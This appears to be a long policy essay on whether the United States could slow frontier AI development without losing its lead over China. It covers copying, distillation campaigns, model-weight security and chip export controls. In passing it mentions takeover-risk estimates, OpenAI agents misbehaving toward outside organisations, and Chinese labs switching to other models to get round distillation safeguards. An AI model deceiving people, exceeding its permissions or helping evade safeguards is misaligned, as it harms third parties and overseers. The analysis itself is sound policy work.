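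The AI Futures Project doubts that more researchers would make up for fewer chips. In its model, a lab that uses AI to multiply its research staff a thousandfold progresses only 25 times faster, because the researchers have to wait for compute to test their ideas. On that model, two to four times as many human researchers would make little difference. The project accepts that China has a big advantage in energy, but expects chips to be the scarcer resource until at least 2028. If the critical period comes in the 2030s instead, it thinks China will be in a strong position.

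China's strategy for deploying AI across the economy is to offer models that are cheap and good enough. Wu (2026) argues in *Are the US’ AI models better than China’s?* that mass adoption of such models may matter more than having the best one. The United States has more chips to run models on, but which country gets more out of AI also depends on how readily businesses and public offices adopt it.

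### Is there a lead of one to three years?

Only the largest estimate of the US lead in models reaches the bottom of that range. If Chinese models as a whole follow scaling01's trend, they would match Mythos Preview in March 2027, just over twelve months after Anthropic's employees first used it. Most other estimates imply that if the US government stopped its labs today, it would have well under a year before China caught up. That is closer to the few months Kokotajlo expects from using up the lead than to the time available in Greenblatt's Plan B.

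The rest of the time would have to come from a wider gap. Parrack calls the compute lead "multiyear", and a government might use it, along with tighter controls on chips and copying, to slow China down. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* that planners should ask how large the gap would be if American labs slowed down, which depends on how much of China's progress is homegrown.

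### What does a lead of a few months decide?

The lead may not matter very much. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) disputes Amodei's claim that if China led in AI, it could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. Drones also need minerals, factories, energy and trained military units, and a better model supplies none of these. Bauschard thinks a lead matters only if it changes what one country can do to the other. The advantage would have to work outside the laboratory, survive the other side's countermeasures and last beyond the next model release.

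In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that how fast people and organisations change will determine how quickly AI has effects. If an army or a hospital takes five years to reorganise around a new technology, getting the model six months early gives it only a small advantage.

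Hacking is probably the best counterexample, because an attacker can use a better model immediately. The difference between 20 successful attacks and none is the kind of concrete gap Bauschard asks for, although the targets were undefended test cases. A few months also matter more when progress is fast. According to scaling01, the length of the software tasks that AI can complete doubles about every four months, so a model eight months behind can complete tasks only a quarter as long. If automating AI research speeds up progress further, an eight-month lag will mean a larger difference in ability.

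This dispute affects how much the United States would lose by slowing down. If the sceptics are right, it could give up its lead in models without losing much power. Otherwise, giving up the lead would be a real sacrifice, even when the safety work justifies it. Despite these doubts, Bauschard agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues.

RAND and Parrack think the United States' larger advantage is in how many copies of a model it can run. If China had equally good models but a ninth of the compute, the United States could still run about nine times as many AI workers. Parrack adds that the ratio could rise to 17. If China has one unit of compute and uses half of it for research, and the United States has nine units and uses the same amount for research, the United States has 8.5 units left to run its models and China has 0.5. This calculation treats all American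 research as a single effort. The ratio would be lower if several American labs each used as much compute for research as China does.

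## Would the lead last if the United States slowed down?

If Chinese labs keep up their speed while American labs slow down, a twelve-month lead allows only twelve months of delay. But Chinese labs might slow down too, because part of their progress comes from American models and methods, and they would have less to copy if American labs produced fewer new ones.

### What Chinese labs owe to American ones

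tilmanr and Schaeffer split the abilities of Chinese models into a homegrown part, which comes from domestic chips, talent and data, and a part that comes from the United States. In the second part they count distillation, smuggled chips, spying, staff who return from American labs, training environments that Chinese labs buy, and the help that American models give Chinese developers. A slowdown wouldn't shrink all of this. A smuggled chip works just as well when American labs have stopped training. But distillation and borrowed algorithms depend on there being something new to take.

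The best-known estimate of the effect is in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which puts the present US lead in models at four to eight months. The paper estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted, because much of China's progress comes from distilling American models and using algorithms that Americans discovered. It doesn't show a calculation, but its figures imply that Chinese labs would slow to between a third and two-thirds of their present speed, since they would take about twelve months to make four to eight months' worth of progress.

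The Substack essay *America First* goes further, suggesting that slowing American labs might slow AI everywhere, even without a treaty. It cites independent AI researcher Gavin Leech's rough breakdown of how much copying and other factors contributed to Moonshot's Kimi K3. If that breakdown is roughly right, the essay says, it is "very plausible" that a slower United States would also slow open models elsewhere. But the author doesn't know how confident Leech is in his numbers and calls the whole argument speculation.

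The evidence on copying is mixed. In September 2026, US agencies accused six Chinese companies of distillation, saying they had bought subscriptions in bulk and taken "capabilities worth billions" since 2024. China's foreign ministry called the accusation groundless. Osmonbekov also quotes an analyst who credits Chinese labs with a version of attention, the mechanism by which a language model relates each piece of text to the others, that needs much less computation. In Interconnects' *Kimi K3*, Nathan Lambert argues that distillation contributed to K3 at most "to a relatively small degree". *On Kimi K3* says distillation clearly contributed but was far from the whole explanation.

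These judgements are about distillation alone, so they don't rule out a large American contribution through algorithms and chips. A better test would be what happens when copying gets harder. Ahmed expects Chinese models to fall further behind after the recent crackdown on distillation. If they do, that would suggest copying mattered, but export controls are also constraining the same labs, so the two effects would be hard to separate.

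### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that the United States leads by six months, measured as the progress its labs make in that time at full speed. Suppose also that both countries now advance at that speed, and that half of China's progress comes from its own work and half from copying.

Let *s* be the fraction of full speed at which the United States runs. The copied half of China's pace shrinks in proportion to *s* and the other half stays the same, so China's pace is 0.5 + 0.5*s*. The gap closes at the difference between the two countries' speeds:

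0.5 + 0.5*s* − *s* = 0.5(1 − *s*) months of progress per month.

In a full pause, *s* is 0 and the six-month lead shrinks by half a month each month, so China catches up after 12 months. At half speed, the lead shrinks by a quarter of a month each month, so China catches up after 24 months. American labs make 12 months' worth of progress in those 24 months, so in both cases they end up 12 months behind where full speed would have taken them.

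The delay is always the lead divided by China's own share of its pace, whatever speed the government chooses.

| China's own share of its pace | Length of a full pause | Length at half speed | Delay to US progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (no copying) | 6 months | 12 months | 6 months |
| 0.8 | 7.5 months | 15 months | 7.5 months |
| 0.5 | 12 months | 24 months | 12 months |
| 0.3 | 20 months | 40 months | 20 months |

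If Lambert is right about K3 and the other kinds of copying are also small, 0.8 is closer to the truth, and copying adds only six weeks to the delay. At 0.3, a six-month lead would be enough for the one to three years that Greenblatt's Plan B assumes.

The example probably makes the slowdown look better than it would be, because it assumes that copying slows as soon as American labs do. American companies already sell their best public models, and Chinese labs could keep training on those models' outputs until they caught up. In the worst case, they would stay at full speed for the six months it took to catch up, and only then drop to half speed. If American labs started again at that point, they would pull ahead, because Chinese labs would have nothing to copy until a new gap opened.

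The AI Futures Project thinks the United States might have a larger lead when it matters most if it slowed capabilities progress while rushing to improve security. American labs can't yet keep out a determined foreign state, so if they race to superhuman AI, China may steal it almost at once.

### Can the United States match China with less compute?

Parrack is hopeful that the lead would last, because a slowdown doesn't use up the lead in compute, which Parrack treats as more important than the lead in models. The argument depends on the estimate that a leading American lab's 3.5-fold advantage in compute makes its research 1.9 times as fast.

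So if China caught up, the American lab could match its rival's research speed with 1/3.5 (about 29%) of its compute and use the rest for safety, security and serving paying customers. Parrack also suggests using twice as much compute for research as the Chinese lab does, which would take 57% of the American lab's compute. By the same rule, its research would then be about 1.4 times as fast as the Chinese lab's, so its lead would grow again.

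Parrack adds that a steadier pace might not slow development much. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have set OpenAI back by weeks to months, and the company has notified more than 100 organisations of misbehaviour by its agents. If slower development avoids such setbacks, a mild slowdown could recover some of the time it loses, but the time saved would be too short to offset a year-long pause.

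There is a puzzle in Parrack's figures. If American research is 1.9 times as fast, the lead in models should be growing quickly, but by most measures it has held steady or narrowed since 2024. Copying would explain this. A Chinese lab that copied nothing would move at 1/1.9, or 53%, of the American speed, which is close to the half in the worked example. (Chinese labs may also simply get more out of each chip, in which case Parrack's 1.9 is too high.)

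But if copying is the explanation, copying also limits what Parrack's plan can achieve. In the worked example, the gap closes whenever the United States goes slower than full speed. The United States can therefore slow down and still extend its lead only if it first makes copying much harder. Parrack does call the American lead "functionally illusory" as long as China can take it overnight.

### Three ways the compute argument could fail

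Parrack considers three objections. China might pool its compute while the United States can't, export controls might fail during the slowdown, or the United States might lose its lead by accident.

Parrack calculates that even if China pooled its compute and put half of it into research, each leading American lab could match that with a small fraction of its own. In the AI Futures Project's forecast, however, the leading American company has at most twice the compute of a pooled Chinese project, so it would need half to two-thirds of its chips just to keep level. Pooling may become less useful later, since CSIS expects that training one leading model by 2030 will take millions of chips, a large part of China's stock. But a slowdown in the next two years would come too early to benefit from that. The United States would therefore have some room to slow down even if China pooled its compute,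 though perhaps much less than Parrack suggests.

A failure of export controls would be worse, because the whole argument depends on the compute lead. Scott Alexander's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, published on Astral Codex Ten, cites projections by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, of the compute each country would add in 2026. Without smuggling, the United States would add 31 times as much as China. With smuggling at its usual rate, it would add ten times as much, and if Washington allowed sales of advanced chips to China, it would add about twice as much.

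If those sales continued until China had half as much total compute as the United States, and each country still divided its compute among its labs as it does now, the leading American lab would have less compute than the leading Chinese lab. Parrack's ratio between the two would fall from 3.5 to about 0.8. This would take years, so a government would have time to notice and reverse course.

The government might not want to enforce its chip controls strictly, however. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, describes American chip policy as undecided between bargaining with China and strict enforcement, and expects something in between. China's own chip factories would erode the lead more slowly. The AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* forecasts that the Chinese chipmaker SMIC will still be behind in 2027 and 2028, so in those years the danger would come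 mostly from chips sold or smuggled into China.

Going by Parrack's figures, the United States would probably still be strong if it lost its lead by accident. With equally good models, its ninefold advantage in AI workers would let it field several AI defenders for every Chinese AI attacker. It could also move chips back into research and regain the lead. This argument is fairly convincing if the two countries are level or nearly level.

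This argument is less convincing if China is clearly ahead, because more copies don't always make up for a weaker model. For instance, K3 never gained full control of browser software in the British and American hacking tests, and it isn't obvious that running nine copies would have changed that.

### Moving only as fast as China would

The United States could let China's progress set its pace. If China is going to build dangerous AI by a certain date whatever the United States does, American labs that reach the same point shortly before then bring the danger forward only slightly. They also get as much time to prepare as they can while keeping the United States ahead.

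The AI Futures Project proposes something like this for its most ambitious form of regulation, in which outside assessors estimate the takeover risk each company creates. The government would cap the risk at the lowest level the United States could reach on its own without falling behind. It would tighten the cap if China regulated too, and relax it if China sped up. In the project's example, racing at full speed carries a 75% risk of takeover, and slowing down as far as the lead allows cuts this to about 40%. The project made up these numbers to illustrate the rule, but they reflect how much danger it expects to remain.

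The government can't follow this rule by measuring China's pace and matching it, because China's pace depends partly on America's. In the worked example, if American labs drop to half speed, Chinese labs slow to three-quarters. If American labs then match that, China speeds up to seven-eighths, and after a few more rounds both countries are back at full speed. The government would instead have to aim for the speed at which China would move if it had nobody to copy, which is half speed in the example. China would still catch up after two years, but it would then have no faster rival to learn from, and the two countries would stay level at half their old speed.

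### Cheap safety rules and expensive slowdowns

Some safety measures would use up little of the lead. Alexander looked at the main American bills, which would make the largest companies publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers and test whether their models could help cause mass casualties. He estimated that testing would cost about $25 million per model, roughly a thousandth of what a future model would cost to train. People at AI labs told him that delay and complexity would raise the total to about 1% of the training cost. He allowed another 1% for the next round of demands, such as outside audits. The full 2% would cut a tenfold American advantage in compute to about 9.8-fold.

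Alexander also equates a tenfold compute advantage with a lead of one to two years. If each doubling of compute adds the same amount of time to the lead, the drop from 10 to 9.8 shortens it by three to six days. He adds that the rules might even help the United States, since secure data centres keep out spies and chips are harder to smuggle when they are tracked.

Alexander's argument is a good answer to people who say that any safety law would hand the race to China. It doesn't show that a national slowdown would use up little of the lead, because he was discussing modest rules and set a pause aside as something most of its supporters want only by treaty. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a much stricter measure. They would let a lab use at most 15% of its compute to improve capabilities, compared with 64% for the lab in their example. They estimate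 that the cap, starting in January 2027, would delay the intelligence explosion, the rapid progress they expect once AI automates AI research, by about a year. They think a year is most likely too little to prevent a takeover, and would use it to arrange something more durable.

### The case against relying on the lead

Critics of a slowdown doubt that a government can manage a lead this carefully. Estimates of the lead's size still differ widely. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* puts the lead in models at two to three months, while Dan Wang puts it at six to nine months in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*. Dividing these estimates by the own shares in the table gives a full pause of anywhere from two months (2 ÷ 1.0) to two and a half years (9 ÷ 0.3). A safety programme that makes sense for a two-month pause would make no sense for one lasting two and a half years.

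A government could start with a mild slowdown and watch the lead, but it would learn slowly. After six months at half speed, a six-month lead would have shrunk by 0.9 months if China's own share were 0.3 and by 2.4 months if it were 0.8. Current methods of measuring the lead give results that differ by more than that. The AI Futures Project, which supports slowing down, accepts that nobody knows what pace is realistic when rivals are outside the government's control.

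A slowed industry might also fail to restart in time. The project assumes that the United States can speed up again if China is about to dominate. But officials would have to notice the threat, agree that it was real and lift the restrictions, and the labs would then have to train new models, which takes months. If the labs needed three months to regain full speed, the government in the worked example would have to end a full pause after nine months, when China was still six weeks behind. If Chinese labs had stopped publishing their best work by then, the government might not realize that it had to end the pause.

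This is a better argument against a full pause than against a partial slowdown. Under a cap on research compute, labs keep their teams and their chips, so restarting is in large part a matter of moving chips from customers back to research. Labs could even restart too abruptly. The AI Futures Project warns that during a pause, labs could stockpile training data and keep finding ways to run models more efficiently, and would have all of that ready when the restrictions ended.

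Automating AI research makes even a short lead more important. ChinaTalk's *AI Race* warns that even very short-lived differences in AI capability could have long-term consequences. In the AI Futures Project's example, labs need 18 months at full speed to get from the Automated Coder, AI that fully automates software engineering, to AI that beats top human experts at almost everything. A country six months ahead would be a third of the way through that period when its rival reached the Automated Coder. In *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, Leavy (2026) describes two ways to win, reaching superintelligence first and owning the open models that everyone else builds on. He thinks Amodei's plan threatens both.

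Automation could shorten the slowdown too. The worked example assumes that China's own pace stays constant, but Chinese labs will also use AI to do research. If their pace rose steadily to twice its starting level over the year, they would catch up with a paused United States in just under nine months instead of twelve.

The Asia Society article argues that a small lead could not be decisive, because AI has no finish line and competitors can copy each advance. It compares this to the American monopoly on nuclear weapons, which lasted only four years. CEPA's *America's AI Advantage Depends on Competition and Compute* predicts that China will reach advanced AI "probably within a handful of years" whatever the United States does. If so, the United States will lose most of its lead anyway, which is a reason to use the lead for some safety work while it lasts.

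If small leads are decisive, the critics are right that losing one would be very damaging. But a decisive lead is useful to the United States only if its AI systems do what their developers intend, and faster research leaves less time to check that they do. According to Parrack, faster research also makes compute more valuable, because labs can use the compute to run more AI systems as researchers. That would help the United States recover from a slowdown, as long as it still had more chips than its rivals.

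## Can the leader stop its models and methods from being copied?

The leader probably can't prevent all copying, especially within the next year. A rival can steal the weights of a finished model, learn the research methods behind it, or use distillation, which means training its own model on the leader's outputs and takes little more than a customer's access. Each route needs a different defence. A lab can keep weights on a few well-guarded machines. Employees know the methods, so the lab has to control who works there and what each person learns. To prevent distillation, it has to identify the copiers among millions of customers.

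### Have foreign states stolen American models?

Gladstone AI, a company that studies AI and national security, conducted more than 100 interviews for *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025). The report concluded that the Chinese Communist Party had "almost certainly" penetrated every American frontier lab. In an earlier investigation, insiders had told the company that foreign states were regularly stealing the weights of leading models. One researcher reported a running joke that their employer was "the leading Chinese AI lab", because China was probably spying on everything it did.

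Outsiders can't check most of this, because the witnesses are anonymous and a joke shows only what people suspected. The public cases that Harris and Harris list are less dramatic. A former Google engineer passed AI trade secrets to Chinese firms, and Chinese state hackers obtained a Microsoft key that opened sensitive data on its cloud servers. These cases show that China has the motive and skill to steal secrets, but neither involved a frontier model's weights.

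The behaviour of Chinese labs is some evidence that model weights aren't regularly stolen. A lab that had Claude's weights would have little reason to question Claude millions of times through false accounts, as several Chinese labs apparently did this year. But the Chinese government could have stolen weights without sharing them, or it could be waiting to steal them. National security professionals told Harris and Harris that China might let an American lab get close to superintelligence, take what it needed and then sabotage the lab's remaining work.

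### RAND's security levels

Nevo, Karpur and colleagues introduced the usual scale for weight security in *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the research organisation RAND. They identified 38 distinct ways to steal weights and estimated which kinds of attacker could carry out each, according to a summary of the same name by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report. Each security level (SL) on this scale corresponds to the strongest attacker a lab could probably keep out.

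| Level | Attackers a lab could probably keep out |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional criminals looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Ordinary operations by the most capable states |
| SL5 | Those states' top-priority operations |

Lisa Thiergart pointed out in the talk *Security* that the labs don't announce their security levels, and said that some researchers still kept weights on their own laptops, although the practice would probably die out. Parrack wrote in October 2026 that the labs were not on track to withstand attacks by a state and would probably need help. That would put them at SL3 or below. This estimate is rough because Parrack relies on RAND's 2024 report rather than a new inspection, and Harris and Harris say most labs had improved somewhat by 2025.

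### What would the top level take?

The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a first set of requirements for protecting AI data centres, gives a target date of 2028 or 2029. Its 43 controls focus on buildings, hardware and staff, because labs have to plan these years ahead. SecurityWeek reported in 2024 that some of the measures RAND wanted could take five years, which also points to 2029. These slower measures include hardware that never releases weights in readable form, and completely isolated networks for training and research.

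Harris and Harris want a new data centre designed for security from the start. Existing ones contain Chinese-made components that could hide surveillance or sabotage devices, and moving the supply chains to the United States would take years. The one-gigawatt site they have in mind would cost tens of billions of dollars. Most of that would pay for chips the lab would probably buy anyway, so the extra cost of security would be much smaller.

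Slower work may be the larger drawback of strong security. Researchers on an isolated network can't freely use outside software or work from home, and they may need approval to see a colleague's results. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, treats keeping researchers productive as part of the problem. A former OpenAI researcher told Harris and Harris that the company's leaders probably neglected security on purpose, because they expected little punishment for weak security and feared that strong security would make them fall behind. The researcher was guessing, but the incentive is real, and it creates the same prisoner's dilemma that stops labs from slowing down alone.

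A government could remove that penalty by holding every lab to the same standard or, more drastically, by taking over the labs. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort to reach the top security level.

A twelve-month pause starting in January 2027 would end around the start of 2028, probably before any lab had reached SL5. In the earlier example, running at half speed spread the same delay over 24 months. That is better for security because slowing research doesn't slow the construction of secure buildings. Security work can also start before any slowdown. Even SL5 doesn't guarantee protection, since the standard defines it as security that "could plausibly thwart" the strongest attackers.

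### Why are research methods harder to protect?

A rival that steals a method can use it to improve every model it trains afterwards, if it has the chips to do so, whereas a stolen model soon becomes outdated. Methods are also harder to protect than models. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) describes them as spread across code, documents, messages, experiments and people, and notes that a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen can give some of them away. It identifies 44 ways they can leak and proposes five security levels like those for model weights. The levels describe what protection is possible, and RAND doesn't prescribe one for labs to reach.

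Insiders are the hardest problem. Harris and Harris write that many researchers at American labs are Chinese nationals, and that China recruits sources through family and financial ties, including among US citizens. Excluding everyone with such ties would punish many innocent people, and the labs would lose some of their best staff, some of whom would go to work for Chinese labs. Closer vetting and narrower access would do less damage but wouldn't catch everyone.

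Employees can also legally take what they know to another lab. California, where most of the labs are based, doesn't enforce agreements that stop employees from joining competitors. A lab can forbid departing researchers to take files, but they will still remember what worked. Each move between American labs gives spies another place to learn the method. Rivals can already read published research, so a ban on publication could protect only new discoveries.

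### How much distillation is there?

Distillation is the form of copying with the best public evidence, most of it from Anthropic. The company doesn't sell access to Claude in China, but its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reported in February that three Chinese labs had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to make over 16 million exchanges with Claude, each consisting of a request and Claude's answer. In June Anthropic also accused Alibaba, and its *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) gave much higher figures. All the counts in the table are minimums.

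| Company | Exchanges in first report | Exchanges in September report |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 28.8 million (22 April to 5 June) | 151 million (May to July) |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million (reported in February) | 23 million (May to July) |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 (reported in February) | 12.1 million (14 days in July) |
| MiniMax | 13 million (reported in February) | — |
| Zhipu | — | 3.4 million (17 days in June and July) |
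| Xiaomi | — | 400,000 (20 days in March and April) |

The September counts add up to about 190 million, twelve times February's total. Part of the increase may come from better detection. Anthropic also accused SenseTime of buying recorded conversations from resellers, and MiniMax of secretly running a service that resold access to American models. Besides collecting training data from Claude, Alibaba used it directly for AI research, including work on the design of its own models.

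*China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, from the American think tank SCSP, cautions that Anthropic's February and June figures are allegations that nobody has independently verified. Anthropic competes with these companies and campaigns for tighter chip controls, so it has an interest in the result.

The US government supports the accusations. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), an advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI dated 8 September, describes distillation as the core of the companies' strategy rather than a supplement to it. The agencies infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, which are better evidence of how hard the companies tried than of how much their models gained.

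Some of the details are also doubtful. The agencies list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI didn't release it until August 2025. They say that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Fable 5. But Moonshot announced K3 just weeks after Fable 5's public release, so the data probably affected only the last stage of K3's training.

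DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called distillation a neutral technique used by developers everywhere, including in the US. The ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington used the issue to suppress Chinese companies. After the June accusation, Tian Feng, a former head of a SenseTime research institute, said that Anthropic was trying to "kick away the ladder", according to *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026).

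Anthropic agrees that distillation is a normal technique and uses it on its own models. It objects to the false accounts and the breach of its terms, which the commerce ministry's general defence of distillation doesn't address.

Beijing may have its own reason to restrain the practice. Anthropic found that Moonshot and DeepSeek were secretly passing some of their customers' requests to Claude. This exposed material from Chinese police contractors and from a user who probably had ties to the Chinese military.

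### Can labs stop distillation?

The leader can make copying harder. Anthropic blocks suspicious requests, demands proof of identity and has Claude summarise its reasoning, because a summary is less useful for training another model. Zhipu gave up trying to copy Fable 5's hacking skills after Anthropic's safeguards spoiled the results. But its researchers then switched to an older Claude model and to another American lab's best model, because they thought the safeguards there were weaker. This is good evidence that safeguards work, but also that safeguards at only one lab mostly lead copiers to switch to other models.

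A common standard would therefore achieve more than separate efforts. The US agencies recommend that companies share intelligence about suspicious customers and subtly alter the answers they give to suspected copiers. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) asks Congress to make clear that distillation attacks are illegal, although a US law would be hard to enforce against a company in Beijing. Anthropic thinks stopping these attacks and closing the gaps in chip controls could secure a 12-to-24-month lead in models. That would be enough for the lower part of Plan B's range, but it depends on both measures working, and Anthropic has an interest in the matter.

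Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, suggests that US labs may be able to stop direct attacks but will struggle to stop Chinese labs from buying conversations from third parties. Even perfect account checks wouldn't help if a genuine customer sold the transcripts. Uren (2026) is more pessimistic in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*.

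The surest defence is to keep the best models off the market. Rivals can't query a model that only the lab's employees can use, though they could still steal it. During a slowdown, a government could let labs sell older models while keeping the newest in-house. The labs would lose revenue, and some foreign customers would choose Chinese models instead.

### The argument for security first

The AI Futures Project's case for slowing down while improving security depends on how likely China is to steal the models a race would produce. Harris and Harris think the risk of theft is so high that until the labs are secure, "there is no lead for us to lose".

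Suppose the United States leads China by six months and its labs need six months at full speed to build a dangerous model. If they race, they keep the six-month lead unless China steals the model, which would cut the lead to zero. If the chance of theft is 80%, the expected lead is 0.2 × 6, or 1.2 months.

At half speed, the same work takes a year. If half of China's progress comes from copying, as in the earlier example, the lead shrinks to three months. But if the labs use that year to cut the chance of theft to 30%, the expected lead is 0.7 × 3, or 2.1 months, so slowing down is better. If the new defences also stopped all the copying, China would slow to half speed too, so the lead would stay at six months and the expected lead would be 4.2 months.

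The result depends mainly on how likely theft is in a race. If the chance is 40% instead of 80%, racing gives an expected lead of 3.6 months, compared with 2.1 months for the slowdown. The two break even at 65%, unless the slowdown also reduces copying. Nobody knows the true probability, and people who distrust Gladstone's anonymous witnesses will estimate it lower. Cutting the chance of theft to 30% in one year may also be optimistic, given how long SL5 would take.

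Labs could do a good deal to improve security without slowing down, such as removing weights from laptops and restricting access to them. Stronger measures, such as isolated networks, would themselves slow research. A slowdown would also leave fewer dangerous models to steal while the defences are incomplete.

### Secrecy also slows safety research

Many of the people who could find faults in a model work outside the lab that made it, and measures against copying can make their work harder. If labs stop publishing their methods and divide projects among small teams, fewer people will understand the whole system well enough to notice misalignment. Showing only a summary of Claude's reasoning makes copying harder, but it also keeps outside researchers from reading the full text, where they might have seen a model planning to deceive someone. Answers altered to hinder distillation could also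 mislead researchers, since a safety test that sends thousands of similar questions may look like distillation.

Amodei and Altman have promised to admit outside evaluators, who need employee-like access to do their job properly. Each one is therefore another insider who could leak models or methods. Labs could reduce that risk by vetting evaluators like staff and having them work only on secure premises, but this would take time and shrink the pool of people willing and able to do the work.

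Labs could keep publishing safety research while holding back the methods that make models more capable. The United States would want China to use some of that safety research, because a misaligned Chinese model could be as dangerous as an American one. But the two kinds of research overlap. Safety researchers helped develop training from human feedback to make models do what people wanted, and the technique also made chatbots good enough to sell.

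## Can chip controls and allied countries preserve the lead?

Chip controls alone can't preserve the lead through a long slowdown, but they could make it last several months longer. No country makes advanced AI chips alone. American companies design most of them, and a Taiwanese company manufactures them with Dutch machines, Japanese materials and South Korean memory. These countries can keep most of the best chips out of China if they act together, but Chinese companies can evade the controls if any one of them doesn't cooperate.

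### How an AI chip is made

Engineers at companies such as Nvidia lay out a chip's circuits with specialised design software, most of it American. CSIS calls this software the bridge between design and manufacturing because it simulates the circuits and turns them into detailed instructions for the factory. China can design AI chips, such as Huawei's Ascend series, but it struggles to replace the software. Huawei plans to remove American components from the whole supply chain, but it would have to write the software almost from scratch.

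The factory then uses light to print the circuits on a disc of silicon. Only the Dutch company ASML sells machines that print with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which can draw the finest lines. It has never shipped one to China, according to Stanciuc's *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (2026). Chinese factories use older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines and build up a fine pattern from several coarser exposures. The chipmaker SMIC reached the 7-nanometre generation this way in 2022, which surprised experts. But each extra exposure takes time and can introduce errors, so the factory produces fewer working chips.

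Japanese companies make most of the world's advanced photoresist, the light-sensitive coating on which chip patterns are printed, and many of the machines that apply it. Chinese suppliers can replace these products mainly for older kinds of chip. TSMC of Taiwan manufactures nearly all the leading American AI chips. South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung make most of the high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the processor and supplies data fast enough to avoid leaving it idle.

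China most clearly lacks substitutes for EUV machines and for high-bandwidth memory, which Anthropic says China can't make at scale. Partly for this reason, China produces few AI chips. Anthropic cites a projection that Huawei would produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Huawei's output could still be growing quickly, since that percentage would halve if Huawei doubled its production while Nvidia quadrupled its own.

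CSIS projected that Huawei would make 1.9 million AI chips in 2024 and 2025, about 41% of China's total stock at the end of 2025. That figure may overstate how many chips China can make alone, because TSMC unknowingly made some of the components.

### Four years of changing rules

In October 2022 the Biden administration banned sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and of the American machines for making them. Nvidia responded with slightly weaker chips that stayed just inside the limits. By CSIS's count, Chinese companies got about 790,000 of these chips before Washington banned them in 2023. Nvidia then designed a weaker chip, the H20. In December 2024 the United States added high-bandwidth memory to the controls.

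The Trump administration stopped H20 sales to China in April 2025 and allowed them again that summer. After a summit with Xi Jinping later that year, Trump said approved Chinese customers could buy the much stronger H200, and in January 2026 officials began reviewing applications one by one, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The chips travelled through the United States so the government could collect a 25% tariff, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

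Officials approved far more chips than Nvidia delivered. Between December 2025 and May 2026, the export-control agency approved licences for more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). That is almost a fifth of the total stock CSIS had projected for China, but the records list the chips as "Approved, not shipped". The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports, citing three people with knowledge of the matter, that the official in charge of the agency pressed staff to work faster.

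Deliveries were still negligible in July, as Li (2026) reports in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*. Then, in the quarter that ended on 25 October, Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of products from the family that includes the H200. At a guessed price of $30,000 each, that would be about 80,000 chips. On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive said these shipments had stopped, but did not say why or for how long. If Nvidia itself chose to stop them, it can also choose to resume them.

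### Rented and smuggled chips

Until recently, American export law covered the sale of chips but not their remote use, so a Chinese lab could rent chips in Malaysia that it couldn't buy. Alibaba and ByteDance were training their flagship models this way in South-East Asia, according to a Financial Times report that Anthropic cites. The House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 in January 2026 to close this gap, but the Senate didn't pass the bill.

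In mid-November the administration issued a rule of its own. Overseas data centres that serve companies from countries such as China and Russia must now identify their end users (Tang, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, 2026). Sellers also need new licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials see a high risk of diversion. Companies with sales already under way have 90 days to get the licences, so the rule won't have its full effect before February 2027 (Johnson, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, 2026). The rule's effect will also depend on data centres finding out who really owns their customers.

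Smuggling is harder to measure. Federal prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two other people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. On 3 December, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China. He said Nvidia had obeyed the export rules and never knowingly diverted chips. Associated Press' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) reports that he blamed a supply chain too complicated to track, in which the culprit might be "our customers' customers' customer".

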